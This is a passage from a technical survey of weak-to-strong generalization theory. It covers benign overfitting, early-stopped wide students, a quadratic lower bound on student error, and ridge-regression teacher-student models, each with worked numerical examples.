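L_S = (1 − η)²

For η = 0.6, the teacher predicts 0.6y + 0.49ζ and has an error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student predicts about 0.6y, which removes the noise but keeps the underestimate, so its error is 0.16. A student trained on true labels would have an error close to zero, so the PGR is 0.24/0.40, or 60%.

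The student's training error is still almost zero, because it has stored the noise in its other features. Suppose it has 1,000 labels and 100 million noise features, and each input's noise features have a total squared length of 10. Any two inputs are nearly orthogonal in these features, so the student can correct its prediction on one training input while barely changing its predictions on the others. On a new input, the 1,000 corrections typically add up to about 0.0015.

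The student could store the 0.6y part in the same way, but minimum-norm interpolation chooses the weight vector with the smallest squared length, and storing this part separately for each example would add about 36 to it. A weight of 0.6 on the feature y fits the same part for all the examples at once and adds only 0.36. The squared length is smallest when the weight on y is 0.594 and the small remainder is stored separately for each example. Ridge regression on y alone, with a penalty of 10/1,000 = 0.01, would give the same weight. The noise features therefore act as a ridge penalty on new inputs, even though the student has fitted its training labels.

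### Which errors the student copies

Xue and colleagues' general theorem divides each model's features into a principal part, which looks much the same in the training data as in the whole population, and a remainder like the noise features above. Only what a model learns through its principal features affects its predictions on new inputs.

Let y be the vector of true labels on the student's m training inputs. The matrix P_T extracts the part of any label vector that the teacher can express through its principal features, and P_S does the same for the student. The theorem compares the trained student with the same model trained on true labels. The mean squared difference between their predictions is approximately

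(1/m) · ‖P_S (I − P_T) y‖²

The vector (I − P_T)y is the part of the truth that the teacher could not learn. Multiplying it by P_S keeps only the part that the student can express through its principal features, which is the part of the teacher's error that the student copies. In the example, (I − P_T)y is (1 − η) · y minus a multiple of the noise. P_S removes the noise, which leaves a vector with squared norm (1 − η)².

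If training on true labels would have made the student nearly perfect, this quantity is also approximately L_S. The student then outperforms its teacher whenever the quantity is clearly smaller than L_T, no matter how closely the student has fitted the teacher's labels.

To test the theory on real models, Xue and colleagues measured the overlap between what the student can express and what the teacher cannot, using the norm of P_S(I − P_T), which requires no true labels. They kept the student fixed and varied the teacher in three settings: 150 small transformers teaching MolBERT about molecules, 22 text-embedding models teaching a stronger one, and 28 small language models teaching Qwen-7B. A smaller overlap went with a lower student error in all three, even though the theory does not strictly apply to Qwen-7B, which they fine-tuned in full. Teacher size predicted student error less reliably.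 On molecules, one teacher with a hidden size of 64 produced a better student than another with a hidden size of 128, probably because it had more pre-training.

### How much depends on better features

Neither theory simulates pre-training. The inputs are random variables, and in principle the student's could be raw measurements from a better instrument.

But the features in both papers are meant to represent pre-trained ones. Wu and Sahai compare their two models to GPT-2 and GPT-4, whose features come from pre-training, and their student's features emphasise the true direction more than their teacher's do. The student in Xue and colleagues' example has an even greater advantage, because one of its features is the answer itself.

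Extra features cannot replace this advantage. If the student in Wu and Sahai's model has 1,000,000 features instead of 100,000, while its 40 favoured directions keep their variance of 40, τ falls from 0.1 to −0.4 and the boundary rises from u = 1.2 to u = 1.7. For n = 100, the student then needs roughly 2,500 labels instead of 250, because the extra unfavoured directions add contamination and no signal.

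Under Xue and colleagues' theorem, the student gains nothing over its teacher when both have the same principal features and the effective ridge penalty is negligible. P_S(I − P_T) is then zero, so the student does as well as it would with true labels. The teacher does equally well, because it has the same features and trained on true labels. Wu and Sahai also conclude that a model cannot improve by training on its own labels, but their argument relies on the doubtful half of their theorem.

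Almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks also require many more input dimensions than training examples, as *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that, for some interpolation rules, overfitting can be benign with Gaussian data and harmful with other data, or the reverse. Later, Oh and colleagues found both benign and harmful overfitting in convolutional students that train their hidden layer.

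## Early stopping in random feature networks (March 2025)

In the benign overfitting results, the student's features suited the task better than the teacher's. Medvedev and colleagues removed this advantage. Their paper, first posted in March 2025 and revised that October, gives the first proof that a student can outperform its teacher only because it is wider. In the version published at a machine learning conference in July 2025, they attributed the effect "simply" to the student's size.

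They also objected to the 2024 theories, arguing that a student that cannot express its teacher's function may merely have a different inductive bias (a built-in preference for some functions over others) rather than being a stronger model. Their own student can express everything the teacher can, but avoids copying it because training stops early. Early stopping had also helped the students in OpenAI's experiments.

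The teacher is a random feature network that makes errors only because it has too few units. The student, assumed to be infinitely wide in the proofs, starts at zero and follows gradient flow on the teacher's outputs.

### How the student changes during training

Let f_t be the student's function after training for a time t. Gradient flow changes each output weight according to how strongly that unit's response correlates with the student's current disagreement with the teacher. A change in the weight then alters the student's prediction at an input x in proportion to the unit's response at x. Adding up these changes over all the units gives the kernel K:

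df_t(x)/dt = −E_x′[K(x, x′)(f_t(x′) − f_T(x′))]

This equation links the predictions at all inputs, but it separates into independent equations along the kernel's eigendirections. If the teacher's coefficient on e_k is b_k and the student's is c_k, then

dc_k/dt = −ψ_k(c_k − b_k), with c_k(0) = 0

and the solution is

c_k(t) = (1 − exp(−ψ_k t)) · b_k

At any moment during training, the student is a copy of the teacher with each coefficient multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. This number grows fastest where ψ_k is largest. The target does not appear in the formula, so the multipliers do not depend on which of the teacher's coefficients are right.

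With a_k as the target's coefficients, the student's error is

L_S(t) = Σ_k ((1 − exp(−ψ_k t)) · b_k − a_k)²

In a direction where the target has no component, a_k is zero and everything the teacher has learned is error. The student has learned only part of that error at any finite time, so it does better than the teacher there. In a direction where the target has a component, stopping early usually makes the student worse, because it shrinks a coefficient that was roughly right. Early stopping therefore helps overall only if the target lies in directions the student learns quickly and much of the teacher's error lies in directions the student learns slowly.

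### An example with two directions

Suppose the kernel has two eigendirections, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the target is (1, 0), which lies entirely in the strong direction. The teacher has a single unit pointing along (3, 1), so it can express only multiples of (3, 1). The multiple closest to the target is (0.9, 0.3). Its error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10, and further training cannot reduce it, because the teacher cannot use the strong part of its unit without the weak part.

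The student learns from this teacher and reaches (0.9(1 − exp(−t)), 0.3(1 − exp(−0.01t))) at time t.

| Time t | Student | Error in the strong direction | Error in the weak direction | L_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.569, 0.003) | 0.186 | 0.00001 | 0.186 |
| 5 | (0.894, 0.015) | 0.0113 | 0.0002 | 0.0115 |
| 100 | (0.900, 0.190) | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| 1000 | (0.900, 0.300) | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

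At t = 1, the student has learned too little of the target and does worse than its teacher. By t = 5, it matches the teacher almost completely in the strong direction but has learned only 5% of the teacher's mistake in the weak one. Its error is then about a ninth of the teacher's. With much more training, it learns the rest of the mistake as well.

The student's error is lowest, about 0.0106, at around t = 7. A student trained on true labels for long enough would have no error, so the PGR at around t = 7 is about 0.89. The exact stopping time is not critical, since the student's error is less than a quarter of the teacher's at any time between 3 and 50.

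This tolerance comes from the large gap between the two eigenvalues. If they were 1 and 0.5, the student would learn the teacher's mistake half as fast as the target, and its error would be about 0.075 even if training stopped at the best time.

Oliveira and Paquette describe early stopping as a spectral cutoff and explain its effect through bias and variance. Suppose that the teacher's unit could, with equal probability, have been (3, −1), which would have made the teacher (0.9, −0.3). The average of the two possible teachers is (0.9, 0). The errors in the strong direction then make up the squared bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over the possible teachers. The errors in the weak direction make up the variance, which comes from the random draw of the teacher. Training reduces the bias and increases the variance, so a good stopping time comes after most of the reduction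 in bias and before most of the increase in variance.

Early stopping alone would not be enough. A student with only the teacher's own unit could express only multiples of (3, 1), and the teacher has already chosen the best of those. More generally, a student with exactly the teacher's units, however many there are, cannot express a better function than the teacher's, whenever it stops. A student with the single unit (3, −1) would do no better in this example, since its error would never fall below 0.136. A wide student has many units that weight the two directions differently, so it can combine them to produce each direction separately and learn the two at different speeds.

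### Why a narrow teacher's errors fall in weak directions

With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, a random unit's weak component is typically about a tenth of its strong component, so (3, 1), where it is a third, is an unlucky draw. But most kernels have many weak directions. Eleven of them, each with an eigenvalue of 0.01, would typically contribute as much in total as the example's single weak direction.

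The linear networks that Medvedev and colleagues study have thousands of weak directions. In these networks the activation function is σ(z) = z, so each unit outputs a random weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables with different variances, so the eigendirections are the input coordinates and the eigenvalues are their variances.

Their theorem uses k strong coordinates with variance 1 and d − k weak ones with variance (d − k)^(−2/3). The target is a linear function of the strong coordinates, and the teacher has (d − k)^(2/3) units. If training lasts for a time of order log M_T, then with probability at least 0.99

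L_S ≤ Õ(k · L_T²)

where the tilde means that the bound leaves out logarithmic factors. The dimension must also exceed k by at least a constant times k³.

An example with a 1,000-unit teacher and one strong coordinate shows where the square comes from. The example also has about 31,600 weak coordinates, each with a variance of 0.001. A typical unit therefore has a squared size of about 1 in the strong coordinate and about 31.6 in the weak ones combined, so it would be almost useless on its own.

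The teacher can weight its 1,000 units so that their strong parts add up. The weak parts point in random directions and largely cancel, which reduces the ratio of weak to strong from 31.6 to about 0.032. The teacher's coefficient on the target is also slightly too low, at about 0.97, because lowering it reduces the error from the remaining weak parts. The total error is about 0.031, of which 0.001 comes from the low coefficient and 0.030 is spread in small amounts over the weak coordinates.

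If training stops at t = ln 1,000, or about 6.9, the student has learned 99.9% of the teacher's strong coefficient and 0.7% of each weak one. This removes almost all of the error in the weak coordinates but keeps the underestimate, so the student's error is about 0.001, roughly the square of the teacher's.

In this theorem, the teacher's error tends to zero as its width grows, and the PGR tends to 1. OpenAI's language students mostly stayed well below that. Medvedev and colleagues therefore constructed a second linear network in which the teacher's error stays about the same at any width. The target is the first coordinate, which has variance 1, and the other d − 1 coordinates each have variance √(α/(d − 1)). The teacher has √((d − 1)/α) units. These choices keep the ratio of weak to strong in the teacher's best combination near α, however large the model. With probability at least 0.99,

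L_T > 0.98 · α/(1 + α)  and  L_S ≤ 100 · L_T²

The theorem guarantees that the student improves on its teacher only if the teacher's error L_T is below 0.01, because otherwise the bound of 100 · L_T² is no smaller than L_T. For a teacher with an error of 0.005, the student's error is at most 0.0025, which is a PGR of at least one half. For a teacher with an error of 0.2, the bound is 4, which is four times the error of always predicting zero.

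The model probably performs much better than this guarantee. If α = 0.25 and the dimension is very large, the estimate used for the 1,000-unit teacher gives a coefficient of 0.8 on the target and an error of 0.2. Early stopping can remove nearly all of the 0.16 of that error that lies in the weak coordinates. This would leave the student with an error of about 0.04, so the factor of 100 seems to come from a loose bound in the proof.

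### The general bound

The paper's main theorem covers any kernel and any target that lies within the K directions with the largest eigenvalues. The first S directions, where S is at least K, count as strong and the rest as weak. The teacher needs enough units to match any function in the strong directions.

The bound depends on a number κ, which measures how well the teacher's units align with the strong directions. Any weighted combination of these units has a strong part and a weak part. Let ρ be the largest possible ratio of the squared size of the weak part to that of the strong part, where each strong part comes from the combination with the smallest output weights. Then

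κ = 1/(1 + ρ)

In the two-direction example, the only unit is (3, 1), so ρ is 1/9 and κ is 0.9.

At least a share κ of the teacher's error lies in the weak directions. The proof relies on the teacher being as good as its units allow. Its error f − f_T must be uncorrelated with every combination g of its units, or else adding a little of g would improve it. Let r be the strong part of the error, and v the weak part of f_T. The target has no weak part, so v is all there is to the error in the weak directions. The condition becomes

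E[r · g_strong] = E[v · g_weak]

When g is the combination whose strong part is r, the left-hand side is E[r²], and the right-hand side is at most √E[v²] · √(ρE[r²]) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore E[r²] ≤ ρE[v²], so the strong part of the error is at most ρ times the weak part. In the example, the two parts are 0.01 and 0.09, a ratio of exactly 1/9.

If the student stops at time t, it has learned at most a share ψ_{S+1} · t of the teacher's coefficient in any weak direction. In the strong directions, its error is at most the teacher's plus a cost for stopping before it has learned the target. Together these give

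L_S ≤ [1 − κ(1 − ψ_{S+1}² t²)] · L_T + δ/(2 − δ),  where δ = exp(−ψ_K t)

For the two-direction example at t = 5, the bound is 0.0136, and the student's actual error is 0.0115.

The bound is useful only if ψ_K · t is large and ψ_{S+1} · t is small. The student must have time to learn the weakest direction that the target uses, but not the directions beyond the cut-off. Both conditions can hold only if ψ_K is much larger than ψ_{S+1}. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5, the theorem guarantees no gain at any stopping time, although the student's best error of 0.075 is still below the teacher's 0.10.

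If the gap is large enough, the student's error is little more than 1 − κ times the teacher's error, L_T. Making the teacher wider reduces both 1 − κ and L_T, because more units cancel more of each other's weak parts. For the linear teacher with 1,000 units, 1 − κ is about 0.03, almost the same as L_T, and multiplying the two gives the quadratic rate.

### ReLU networks

The linear theorem relies on a spectrum with only two levels, which Medvedev and colleagues chose for the proof. For ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the spectrum arises naturally, and higher-degree polynomials have smaller eigenvalues. A student that stops training at a suitable time has therefore learned the teacher's low-degree components and hardly any of the higher-degree ones.

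The theorem applies to targets that are even polynomials of degree at most k, where k is even, and the target may also have a linear part. The teacher needs a width of at least order d^(2k), and the student trains for a time of order log M_T. Then, with probability at least 1 − 3/M_T,

L_S ≤ C · (log² M_T + log² L_T)/√M_T · L_T

where C depends only on the dimension d and the degree k. If the teacher grows while the dimension stays fixed, L_S/L_T tends to zero and the PGR tends to 1.

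The factor 1/√M_T comes from choosing the cut-off S between strong and weak directions. A higher cut-off leaves only directions with smaller eigenvalues as weak, so less of the teacher's error in weak directions reaches the student. But it also counts more directions as strong, and the student copies the teacher's errors in those. Leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on d and k, the bound on the share copied from strong directions is of order 1/(ψ_S² M_T), and the bound on what reaches the student from weak directions is of order ψ_{S+1}². They balance when ψ_S² is about 1/√M_T, which makes both of order 1/√M_T.

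To express the gain as a power of the teacher's error, Medvedev and colleagues also need to know that a teacher of a given width cannot be too accurate. For this they assume Gaussian universality, meaning that test error stays the same if Gaussian variables with the same covariance replace the features. Under this assumption, and for d above 200, L_T is at least of order M_T^(−1.02). The factor 1/√M_T is then at most of order L_T^0.49, and the bound becomes

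L_S = Õ(L_T^1.49)

In higher dimensions, the exponent approaches 1.5. The researchers expected the true exponent to be higher, and Oliveira and Paquette later obtained an exponent of 2 for single-degree targets, also assuming Gaussian universality.

The widths in the theorem are very large. For a quadratic target in 32 dimensions, d^(2k) is about a million units. Even at that width, the bound may not imply a gain, because C includes the factor 1/ψ², where ψ is the eigenvalue at degree k. This factor grows like d^(2k+2) and is of the order of a billion for the same target. The theorem therefore describes the limit of very wide teachers and cannot predict how much a student would gain from a teacher of ordinary size.

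### Simulations with smaller teachers

The simulations cover much narrower networks. For ReLU, Medvedev and colleagues used a linear target and teachers with at most 256 units, and for each teacher they recorded the student's error at the best stopping time. The results fitted the curve

L_S = 1.18 · L_T^1.85

According to this curve, a teacher with an error of 0.2 produces a student with an error of about 0.06, and the PGR is at least 0.70. When the teacher's error is 0.8, the student's is 0.78, so a student barely improves on a very poor teacher.

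The fitted exponent of 1.85 is above the proven 1.49, as the authors expected. But the fit uses only five teacher widths, all far below those in the theorem, and only 32 dimensions, while the theorem assumes more than 200 to get its exponent. The fit is better evidence that small networks show the effect than that the theorem's exponent is right.

The linear simulations followed the theorem more closely. They used one strong coordinate, teachers with 128 to 4,096 units, and a dimension of M_T^(3/2), which reaches about 262,000 for the widest teacher. The fitted curve was

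L_S = 1.12 · L_T^2.03

A teacher with an error of 0.05 would thus produce a student with an error of about 0.0026. As the teachers grew wider, the ratio of L_S to L_T² at the best stopping time approached 1. The constants in the proof are therefore much larger than necessary, at least for this model.

The teacher's labels alone are not enough to find the best stopping time. The experimenters found it by measuring the student's error against the true target throughout training and picking the point where it was lowest. In the theorems, the stopping time depends on ψ_K, the smallest eigenvalue among the directions that may contain the target. Someone applying the method would need to know roughly how complex the target is, or have some true labels to check against.

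### Errors that early stopping leaves in place

The student's greater width helps only if the target lies in directions where the student's kernel has large eigenvalues. Suppose the two-direction example is reversed, so that the target is (0, 1) and the teacher's unit points along (1, 3). The teacher is now (0.3, 0.9), and its error is still 0.10. The teacher's mistake now lies in the direction with eigenvalue 1, and the target lies in the direction with eigenvalue 0.01. The student therefore learns the mistake almost at once and the target about a hundred times more slowly. The student's error is about 1.00 at t = 5 and 0.28 at t = 100, and it never falls below 0.10. A student of any width would fail in the same way, because the formula for the student's coefficients already assumes infinite width.

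Medvedev and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the target lies in the kernel's leading directions, which they describe as the student's kernel correctly capturing the prior. This is a weaker requirement than the better features of the benign overfitting models, since it favours neither the student nor the teacher and needs no earlier training. It still restricts the task, because for a ReLU network on the sphere the target has to be a low-degree polynomial. The theorem therefore shows that width helps on tasks that are simple in this sense.

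Early stopping also removes less of the teacher's error when the target is more complex. If the target has a component of degree four, the student must train long enough to learn it. By then the student has also learned the teacher's errors in the constant, linear and quadratic directions, because those have larger eigenvalues. It can still filter out errors of degree six and above.

Even when the kernel suits the target, the student inherits the teacher's underestimate of it. In the original two-direction example, the teacher's coefficient on the target is 0.9, and the student's approaches 0.9 from below. The student's error is therefore at least 0.01 at every stopping time, which is the square of the teacher's error of 0.10. In the same paper, Medvedev and colleagues prove that no stopping time or choice of features can improve on this quadratic rate.

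## The limit on how far a student can surpass its teacher (2025)

Medvedev and colleagues state the quadratic limit as a lower bound on the student's error. If the target has E[f(x)²] = 1, then

L_S ≥ (√(1 + 3L_T) − √(1 − L_T))² / 4 ≥ (3/4) · L_T²

The bound holds for any activation function, number of units and stopping time, even if the teacher and student have entirely different features. It requires only that both models have a property called shrinkage optimality, which many training rules guarantee.

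### Shrinkage optimality

A predictor g is shrinkage-optimal with respect to its training target h if scaling g towards zero cannot bring it closer to h:

E[(g(x) − h(x))²] ≤ E[(αg(x) − h(x))²] for every α from 0 to 1

The teacher (0.9, 0.3) has this property with respect to the target (1, 0). For example, halving the teacher raises its error from 0.10 to about 0.33. The predictor (1.2, 0) does not have the property, because multiplying it by 5/6 gives the target.

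The right-hand side is a quadratic function of α, and its minimum is at α = E[gh]/E[g²]. No α below 1 can be an improvement if this minimum is at 1 or higher, which gives an equivalent condition:

E[g(h − g)] ≥ 0

The theorem assumes that the teacher satisfies this condition with respect to the true target f, and that the student satisfies it with respect to f_T.

Least squares on a fixed set of features always meets the condition. If g is a weighted sum of the features, so is αg, and least squares would have returned αg if αg were closer to h than g is. The same argument works for any convex set of functions that contains zero, such as the functions whose weight vector has at most a certain length.

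Gradient flow from zero meets the condition at every stopping time. It multiplies each coefficient b_k of its training target by a number m_k = 1 − exp(−ψ_k t), which lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

E[g(h − g)] = Σ_k m_k(1 − m_k) · b_k²

and no term in this sum is negative. Ridge regression with unlimited data has the same form, with m_k = ψ_k/(ψ_k + λ).

Other penalties work too, provided they are convex and smallest when all the weights are zero. Shrinking the weights of a linear model then never increases the penalty. If αg were closer to h than g is, it would also have a lower total loss, and training would have produced it instead.

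### The geometric proof

Like the proof of the misfit theorem, this proof treats functions as points. In the misfit proof, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the target meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Shrinkage optimality gives the same lower bound on the angle when the zero function replaces the target. The points where the lines to a segment's two ends meet at 90 degrees or more make up the ball with that segment as its diameter. The student therefore lies in the ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher, and L_S is at least the squared distance from the target to this ball. The ball has its centre at f_T/2 and a radius of √E[f_T²]/2.

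Suppose that the teacher has made the best possible use of its units. Its error is then uncorrelated with its own output, so E[f · f_T] = E[f_T²] = 1 − L_T. The radius is √(1 − L_T)/2, and the squared distance from the target to the centre is

E[(f − f_T/2)²] = 1 − (1 − L_T) + (1 − L_T)/4 = (1 + 3L_T)/4

Subtracting the radius from the distance and squaring the result gives the bound.

A teacher that was stopped early or trained with a ridge penalty may have a smaller E[f_T²] than an optimally trained teacher with the same error. This makes the ball smaller and moves it further from the target, so the bound still holds.

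For the teacher (0.9, 0.3), the centre is (0.45, 0.15) and the radius is 0.474. The target is 0.570 from the centre, so it is 0.096 from the ball, and the student's error is at least 0.0092. The nearest point in the ball is about (0.908, 0.025). A student whose only feature points in the direction of this point would reach it by least squares, but choosing that feature would require knowing the target. No higher bound therefore holds without further assumptions about the student's features.

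Oliveira and Paquette later derived a slightly stronger bound, L_S ≥ L_T², for a very wide student whose units come from the same distribution as the teacher's. Their result concerns deterministic equivalents, which are explicit formulas that closely approximate the random errors of large models. Averaged over the random draw of its units, the teacher misses a share s_k = ν/(ψ_k + ν) of the target's coefficient a_k in each direction, where ν is smaller for wider teachers. In these terms,

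L_T = Σ_k a_k² s_k  and  L_S ≥ Σ_k a_k² s_k²

because the student cannot restore what the teacher has missed. The a_k² add up to 1, so the two sums are weighted averages of s_k and of its square. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, which gives L_S ≥ L_T².

### What the bound allows

The table gives the smallest student error that Medvedev and colleagues' theorem allows. The last column gives the share of the teacher's error that such a student would remove. This share equals the student's PGR if training on true labels would have given it zero error.

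| Teacher error L_T | Minimum student error L_S | Largest share of error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10% |

When the teacher's error is small, the minimum is close to L_T². The factor of 3/4 in the simpler form of the bound is exact only at L_T = 2/3.

A teacher that has learned almost nothing cannot produce a good student. If the teacher's error is 1 − ε for small ε, the student's error is at least about 1 − √ε. A teacher with an error of 0.99 might have a student with an error of 0.90. That is a large improvement relative to how little the teacher had learned, but the student is still only slightly better than always predicting zero. In the published abstract, Medvedev and colleagues contrast this with boosting, which combines many predictors slightly better than chance into an accurate one.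 Boosting can do this because it checks each predictor against the true labels.

PGR does not measure how close a student is to this limit. Suppose two students would both have had zero error if trained on true labels. The first has an error of 0.20 and its teacher has an error of 0.50, while the second has an error of 0.04 and its teacher has an error of 0.10. Both have a PGR of 60%. The first has almost reached the minimum of 0.19, but the second's error is more than four times the minimum for its teacher. The theorems in which PGR approaches 100% are consistent with the limit because the teacher's error approaches zero at the same time.

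The simulated linear networks came close to the bound. For a teacher error of 0.05, the minimum student error is 0.0024, and their fitted curve gives 0.0026. The small ReLU networks were further from the bound. Their error was 0.06 against a minimum of 0.034 when the teacher's error was 0.2, and 0.78 against a minimum of 0.49 when the teacher's error was 0.8.

### Chains of students

A student could become the teacher of a second student, which could then teach a third, and so on. Medvedev and colleagues proved that if each student is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the one before it, every student in the chain satisfies

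L_S ≥ (1 − √(1 − L_T))² ≥ (1/4) · L_T²

where L_T is the error of the original teacher. The number of rounds makes no difference, and each student may have different features and a different stopping time.

Each student lies in the ball between zero and its predecessor, so it cannot be further from zero than its predecessor. The original teacher is at most √(1 − L_T) from zero, and so is every student after it. The target is at a distance of 1 from zero, so every student is at least 1 − √(1 − L_T) from the target.

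For teacher errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the minimum student errors are 0.0026, 0.086 and 0.47. These minimums are lower than those for a single student because a chain of students can turn towards the target in small steps, and each step loses little length. Starting from the teacher (0.9, 0.3), ten students with one well-chosen feature each could turn 1.8 degrees at a time until the last one points exactly at the target. That student would be (0.944, 0), with an error of 0.0032. Choosing these features would again require knowing the target.

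Chains can also help when all the students have the same kernel and its eigenvalues are close together. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5, a single student could reduce the teacher's error only from 0.10 to 0.075. Each further student shrinks the weak coefficient by a larger factor than the strong one, so the ratio between them grows along the chain. With ten students that each stop at t = 5.2, the final error is about 0.041. No number of students can bring the error below 0.01, because no student's coefficient on the target can exceed the teacher's 0.9.

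### When the bound does not apply

The bound applies however good the student's features are, because the proof places no conditions on them. The published abstract explicitly includes students whose features are pre-trained or otherwise more informative. In Xue and colleagues' example, the student has the answer itself as a feature, yet its error of 0.16 is still above 0.126, the minimum the bound allows when the teacher's error is 0.40.

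The limit does not always apply to a student that starts from a pre-trained function rather than from zero. Gradient flow then moves each coefficient from its starting value towards the teacher's, so the ball's diameter runs from the starting function to the teacher. This ball can contain the target, and then the geometry sets no lower limit on the error.

For example, suppose pre-training has left a student at (1.2, 0), with an error of 0.04. It then trains on labels from the teacher (0.9, 0.3), with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01. At t = 1.1, it has reached about (1.0, 0.003), with an error of about 0.00001, which is much lower than the error of either its starting point or its teacher. The student is not shrinkage-optimal, since scaling it down slightly would bring it closer to its teacher.

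A penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights has a similar effect. The student then minimises its squared error on the teacher's labels plus λ‖w − w_0‖², where w_0 is the pre-trained weight vector. In the same example, λ = 0.5 gives an error of about 0.00003. Without a penalty or early stopping, a linear student with unlimited labels reaches the same function from any starting point, and the bound applies again.

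The bound depends on the function the student starts from, so it can apply to a student built on a pre-trained network. If researchers freeze a pre-trained network and train only a new output layer whose weights start at zero, the student uses pre-trained features but still starts from the zero function. The bound then applies if the student trains by gradient flow on squared error with unlimited labels.

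The bound also limits only squared error, not classification accuracy, so Wu and Sahai's near-perfect classifier does not contradict it. Even in regression, scaling up the student's predictions to match the variance of the true labels can bring the error below the bound, and this uses only one number from the true labels. In the original two-direction example at t = 5, rescaling the student's output to a mean square of 1 reduces its error from 0.0115 to about 0.0003, below the minimum of 0.0092.

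Finally, the theorem does not cover a teacher that has overfitted a finite sample. Such a teacher may be the best fit to its own noisy labels, but its predictions on new inputs can be so large that shrinking them would make them more accurate. Suppose the target is (1, 0) and the teacher has learned (1, 1), with the second coefficient coming entirely from noise. Its error is 1, the same as always predicting zero, and halving its output would reduce the error to 0.5. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, a student stopped early, at t = 5, has an error of about 0.002, whereas the bound, if it applied, would rule out any error below 1.

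Medvedev and colleagues exclude this kind of teacher by giving theirs unlimited true data. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers trained on finite noisy samples. It finds cases in which more data does not reduce a poorly regularised teacher's error but drives its student's error towards zero.

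## Students that correct an under-regularised teacher (May 2025)

If a teacher has overfitted noisy labels, a student can improve on it by shrinking the teacher's predictions. Moniri and Hassani worked out when this happens in a paper posted in May 2025 and published at NeurIPS that year. Their student and teacher have the same features and differ only in their ridge penalties and number of training examples.

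### Two ridge regressions in a row

The inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors with independent coordinates of variance 1. The target is ⟨β*, x⟩, where β* is a random vector of length 1. The teacher uses ridge regression with penalty λ_T to fit n_T examples, each labelled with the target plus independent noise of variance σ². It then labels n_S fresh inputs, and the student fits those labels the same way, with penalty λ_S.

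The dimension and both sample sizes grow together, so that two ratios stay fixed:

γ_T = d/n_T  and  γ_S = d/n_S

A model with a ratio above 1 has fewer examples than dimensions and is over-parameterised. In this limit the random test errors settle at fixed values. If β_T is the teacher's weight vector and β_S the student's, then L_T = ‖β_T − β*‖² and L_S = ‖β_S − β*‖². (Moniri and Hassani test on noisy labels, which adds σ² to both errors and does not affect the comparison.)

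The best penalty for the teacher is

λ_T* = σ²γ_T

so a teacher with noisier labels or fewer examples needs a larger one. A teacher with a smaller penalty than this is under-regularised. In the conference version, Moniri and Hassani add that, by Gaussian universality, the inputs need not be Gaussian.

### Halving the teacher's weights

Suppose the teacher is trained without a penalty on twice as many examples as dimensions (γ_T = 1/2), and the label noise has variance σ² = 1. Its weight vector is β* + z, where z comes entirely from the label noise and is almost orthogonal to β*. The squared length of z is σ²γ_T/(1 − γ_T) = 1, so the teacher's error is 1, as for the overfitted teacher (1, 1) in the earlier example.

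With unlimited labels from this teacher, the student minimises ‖β − β_T‖² + λ_S‖β‖², and the solution is

β_S = β_T/(1 + λ_S)

For λ_S = 1, the student halves the teacher's weights and learns β*/2 + z/2. The missing half of the target adds 1/4 to its error and the remaining half of the noise adds another 1/4, so its total error is 0.5, half the teacher's.

Shrinking helps because squared error penalises a small underestimate very little. If the student shrinks every weight by a fraction r, it adds r² to the error from the target and subtracts 2r − r² from the error from the noise. Shrinking by 1% adds 0.0001 and subtracts 0.0199. The total error is lowest at r = 1/2, so the best penalty here is λ_S = 1, which halves the weights. Stopping gradient flow at t = ln 2 would also halve them.

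This student shrinks the target and the noise equally, so its predictions remain exactly proportional to the teacher's. They have the right size on average, but they rank inputs in the same order as the teacher's, and a classifier that used only their signs would gain nothing. The early-stopped students of Medvedev and colleagues could do more because their kernels had strong and weak directions. Here every direction has the same variance, so the student cannot filter out the noise selectively.

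### Which teachers a student can improve on

The same reasoning works for any ridge teacher. In a direction where the student's inputs have sample variance s, its penalty removes a share r = λ_S/(s + λ_S) of the teacher's weight. The error formula that Moniri and Hassani derive is equivalent to

L_S = L_T − 2·E[r]·⟨β_T, β_T − β*⟩ + E[r²]·‖β_T‖²

where E averages over the directions. The last term is a cost. The middle term is a benefit only if ⟨β_T, β_T − β*⟩ is positive, which means that the teacher is not shrinkage-optimal. The quadratic limit therefore does not apply to its students. In this model the inner product is positive exactly when λ_T is below λ_T*.

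Moniri and Hassani's main theorem for ridge regression distinguishes three cases:

- If λ_T ≥ λ_T*, no ridge student outperforms the teacher, whatever its penalty and number of labels.
- If λ_T < λ_T* and γ_S < 1, the student outperforms the teacher for every penalty between zero and some upper limit.
- If λ_T < λ_T* and γ_S > 1, the student outperforms the teacher only within a band of penalties, and only if the teacher is under-regularised enough. Otherwise it never does.

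For a student with unlimited labels and a teacher with γ_T < 1 and no penalty, the upper limit in the second case is 2L_T/(1 − L_T). Any positive penalty below 0.67 therefore helps when the teacher's error is 0.25. If the teacher's error is 1 or more, as in the halving example, every positive penalty helps.

An over-regularised teacher already underestimates the target, and the student's own shrinkage makes this worse. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an identity that separates the effects. Let T be the linear operation that turns a set of labels into a trained student, e the teacher's error, and b = f − Tf the part of the target that the student would miss even with true labels. Then

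L_T − L_S = (‖e‖² − ‖Te‖²) − ‖b‖² + 2⟨Te, b⟩

The bracket is the error that the student filters out, ‖b‖² is the error added by the student's own bias, and the last term depends on how the two models' errors overlap. Suppose the teacher has learned half of the target, without noise, and the student halves the teacher's labels. The three terms are 0.1875, −0.25 and −0.25, so the student's error is 0.3125 higher than the teacher's. In the halving example with a noisy teacher, the noise is orthogonal to the target, so the overlap is zero and the gain is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

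### Students with fewer labels than dimensions

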